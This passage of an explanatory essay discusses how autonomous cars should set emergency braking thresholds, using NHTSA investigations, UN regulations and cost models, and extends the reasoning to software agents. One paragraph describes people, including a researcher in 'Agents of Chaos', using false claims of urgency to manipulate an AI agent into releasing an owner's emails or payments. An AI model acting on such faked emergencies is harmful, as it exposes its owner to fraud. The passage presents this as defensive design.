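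| | Real emergency | Harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes hard | 99 | 1,000 |
| Car carries on | 1 | 998,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 hard stops (9%) are for real emergencies, so a passenger would experience about ten unnecessary hard stops for each necessary one.

On the costs above, this detector is well worth having. Its false alarms cost 1,000 and the missed emergency costs another 1,000, compared with 100,000 if the car never reacted. But it only helps if people leave it switched on. Suppose a stricter detector catches 95% of emergencies and gives false alarms for only 0.01% of harmless events. Almost half of its hard stops are necessary, and its total cost is 5,100, compared with 2,000 for the sensitive detector. The stricter detector still does better overall if just over 3% of owners switch off the sensitive one out of annoyance and nobody switches off the stricter one.

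### How people react to braking for nothing

Many drivers of real cars have complained about unnecessary braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation by the US road safety agency into 695,000 Teslas. Drivers had reported that their cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead while cruise control or a more advanced driving system was on. The agency received 1,182 complaints, and reports to Tesla brought the total to about 25,900. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road. NHTSA identified no collisions and cited a low demonstrated hazard, but it added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

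This braking came from the car's routine driving systems, which are separate from its automatic emergency braking. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds is braking at about 3.4 m/s², which would not count as an emergency manoeuvre under the UN definition. A company that reviewed only its emergency manoeuvres would miss most stops of this kind.

Unnecessary braking has caused more harm elsewhere. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks. Of 347 reports that may involve false emergency braking, 24 mentioned a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. The same truck models had a significantly lower rate of claims when fitted with another emergency braking system, so false alarms depend partly on the system's design. Claims Journal (2019)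 reported more than 840 complaints about unnecessary braking in the Nissan Rogue, with 14 crashes and five injuries linked to the problem.

None of these figures shows how often false alarms happen or how often they end in a crash. Most drivers who brake for nothing and carry on safely probably never report it, while those who crash have good reason to.

The Tesla drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Some people stop using the system. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11471539*, an owner describes switching off cruise control after the third false stop of a trip and hesitating to use it again. One complaint can't show how common this is, but it suggests that false alarms do more harm when they are repeated. Passengers in a driverless vehicle have no accelerator or off switch, so a regulator may have to act for them. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports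 that EasyMile, which runs autonomous shuttles, had to suspend operations because of unexpected braking.

Braking can also harm people in the vehicle behind. If a lorry is following closely, C might be 5 instead of 1, which raises the threshold from about 0.1% to 0.5%. A car with rear sensors could adjust for this. It should still brake for a child when a lorry is close behind, but it can reasonably require slightly stronger evidence that the shape is a child.

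### Slowing down before it is certain

A car can avoid some of these hard stops by braking early and gently, as in the Fuzzy Safety Model described in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*.

 The 2023 paper traces the idea to defensive driving by humans.

For example, a ball rolls into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and a child follows it one second later. If the car has kept its speed, it now needs to brake at 6.0 m/s², which is an emergency under the UN definition. If it began braking at 2 m/s² when the ball appeared, it needs only 4.1 m/s².

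The decision rule can include this gentler response. In the invented example below, a missed emergency still costs 1,000.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Share of the loss prevented if it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0% |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.05 | 40% |
| Brake fully | 1 | 90% |

Gentle braking has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a real emergency is between about 0.01% and 0.19%, and full braking is better above that. If the car could only brake fully or carry on, it would brake fully from 0.11%, so the gentle option prevents some unnecessary hard stops. It also gives the sensors more time.

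Under the decision rule, the car should brake fully at a 1% chance of hitting a child, because the child has so much more to lose than the passengers. Blending the two limits in proportion to the probability would be a mistake. With the logistic model's 50% thresholds, 2 m/s² for routine driving and 5 m/s² for emergencies, a 1% chance would raise the limit to only 2.03 m/s².

Gradual changes can also confuse other people. The collision rules at sea require a change of course or speed to be large enough for another vessel's crew to notice, and warn against a series of small changes. Similarly, a pedestrian deciding whether to cross may not notice a car slowing if it brakes too gently. The first stage of braking should therefore be gentle enough for passengers but strong enough for pedestrians to notice. Once the evidence justifies full braking, the vehicle should apply it without intermediate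 stages, unless passengers are standing.

### What the emergency permits and when it ends

An emergency limit should loosen only what the emergency requires. Regulation 157 permits full braking, but a car may swerve across a lane marking only if this is at least as safe as braking and doesn't force another vehicle to slow down more than it can manage. A bystander minimum can drop by a fixed amount. When changing lanes in a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car may make an approaching driver brake at 3.7 m/s² instead of 3.0, but it should aim not to exceed that.

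The return to routine needs its own condition. Under the regulation, the system may end an emergency manoeuvre only when the imminent collision risk has disappeared or the driver has switched the system off. On a literal reading, the risk can disappear very early. Suppose a car at 50 km/h has an obstacle 17 metres ahead and brakes at 8 m/s². At first it needs to brake at 5.7 m/s² or more to stop in time. After half a second it is still doing 36 km/h but needs only 4.4 m/s², so the situation no longer meets the definition of imminent collision risk.

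If the car eased off at that point, the braking needed could soon rise above 5 m/s² again, and the car would lurch between its two limits. A designer can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for leaving the emergency than for entering it. If the car had to keep braking hard until the braking needed fell below 2 m/s², it would slow to about 18 km/h before easing off. It could also return to routine as soon as the obstacle had clearly left its path.

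A lane keeping system continues to drive after an emergency manoeuvre, but after a minimum risk manoeuvre it switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it until they restart the engine. This makes sense because a car that has avoided an obstacle may be working perfectly, while one that has stopped for an unresponsive driver or a fault needs a human to check what went wrong. Similarly, a payment agent could resume paying ordinary bills after holding one payment, but wait for its owner after holding several in one night.

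### Who may declare an emergency

In a lane keeping system, the software determines when there is an emergency. The driver can always brake harder than the system, but cancelling is more difficult because the system may delay switching off until the collision risk has gone. The drafters had disagreed about this for years. GlobalAutoRegs' *Protective Braking for ACSF* (2015) records a discussion that year in which the carmakers' association wanted drivers to be able to override the system at any time. Germany wanted to prevent a driver's mistake from causing a wrong reaction, and the chair suggested making an override "difficult" for a certain time.

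If only 9% of hard stops are for real emergencies, a driver who cancels one will usually be right. But cancelling at random would lose almost all the benefit of the stops, so the override should depend on whether the driver has information that the car lacks. Regulation 157 already requires the system to detect whether the driver is looking at the road. A designer could let an attentive driver cancel at once and require a longer, deliberate input from one who has just looked up from a phone.

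Software agents receive many of their alarms from people, who may be lying. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, a researcher falsely claimed that time was running out. An agent should treat such a claim as evidence to check, and it may count against the person making it. Suppose that 1% of strangers who ask for an owner's emails are impostors, and that 90% of impostors but only 5% of honest people say the matter is urgent. A claim of urgency raises the chance that the stranger is an impostor from 1% to about 15%.

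The trigger should therefore rest on facts that the person asking can't control. For example, a payment agent can check with the bank when a transfer will leave, instead of relying on an email that says the money leaves in ten minutes. Once fraudsters learn what triggers the emergency rule, the false alarm rate may also rise above the one the designer measured before launch.

It helps to limit what the agent may do in a declared emergency. If it may hold a payment but may not send one, reveal a message or change a password, a fraudster who fakes an emergency can only cause a delay. Even a delay can hurt a landlord waiting for rent, so the agent should hold each payment only once and tell both the payer and the recipient why.

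### Updating the limits after deployment

Regulators increasingly expect companies to keep checking their systems while they are in use. The first global rules for fully autonomous driving, adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to monitor and report real-world performance and equip vehicles to store safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) says the rules rely more on safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules can also change. A workshop on applying them first met in October 2026, and its intended results include proposals for amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

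A company can't tell from safety reports alone whether people accept the limits. Regulation 171, on driver assistance, defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision in which someone needed medical help or a device such as an airbag went off. Based on the agency's findings, none of the 25,900 Tesla reports would qualify. A company that wants to learn about thresholds has to record unpleasant stops as well as harmful ones.

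Complaints can fill part of that gap, but their number depends on publicity. NHTSA noted that complaints about Teslas coincided with a recall, media coverage and the opening of its own investigation. They fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Software updates that Tesla released in early 2022 to address the problem may explain much of the decline, but some owners may have stopped reporting the problem or using the system. The company can separate these explanations by counting unnecessary stops per 1,000 kilometres driven with the system on.

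Each complaint also needs to reach the right part of the specification.

| What the record and interviews show | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Hard stop with nothing in the road | Detector or trigger |
| Real hazard, but the car reacted late | Early braking, or the probability it requires |
| Justified stop that injured a passenger | Emergency limit, seats or warnings |
| Hard braking after the hazard had gone | Condition for returning to routine |
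| Repeated discomfort at red lights | Routine limit |
| Cyclists report close passes | Bystander minimum |

If passengers complain that the car braked hard for a plastic bag, for example, the company should improve the detector. Lowering the emergency braking limit would make false alarms less unpleasant, but the car would also brake too gently when a child is in the road.

Interview answers can replace the invented values of C and L in the decision rule. A researcher could ask passengers who have just felt an unnecessary hard stop how many such stops they would accept to prevent one serious collision. Someone who answers 500 is in effect setting C at 1 and L at 500, which gives a threshold of about 0.2%. The researcher should put the same question to pedestrians and to drivers who were behind the car, since their answers may be very different.

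This kind of feedback will tend to make a car less sensitive over time, because false alarms are common and missed emergencies are rare. Engineers would hear about unnecessary stops every week but might go years without hearing that a car had failed to detect a child. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 99% of emergencies, a company needs to see it catch about 300 real ones in a row. If one event in 10,000 is an emergency, that takes three million events, during which the detector described earlier would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

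Before raising the threshold, the company should therefore run the new version on recordings of past emergencies and near misses and count how many it would have missed.
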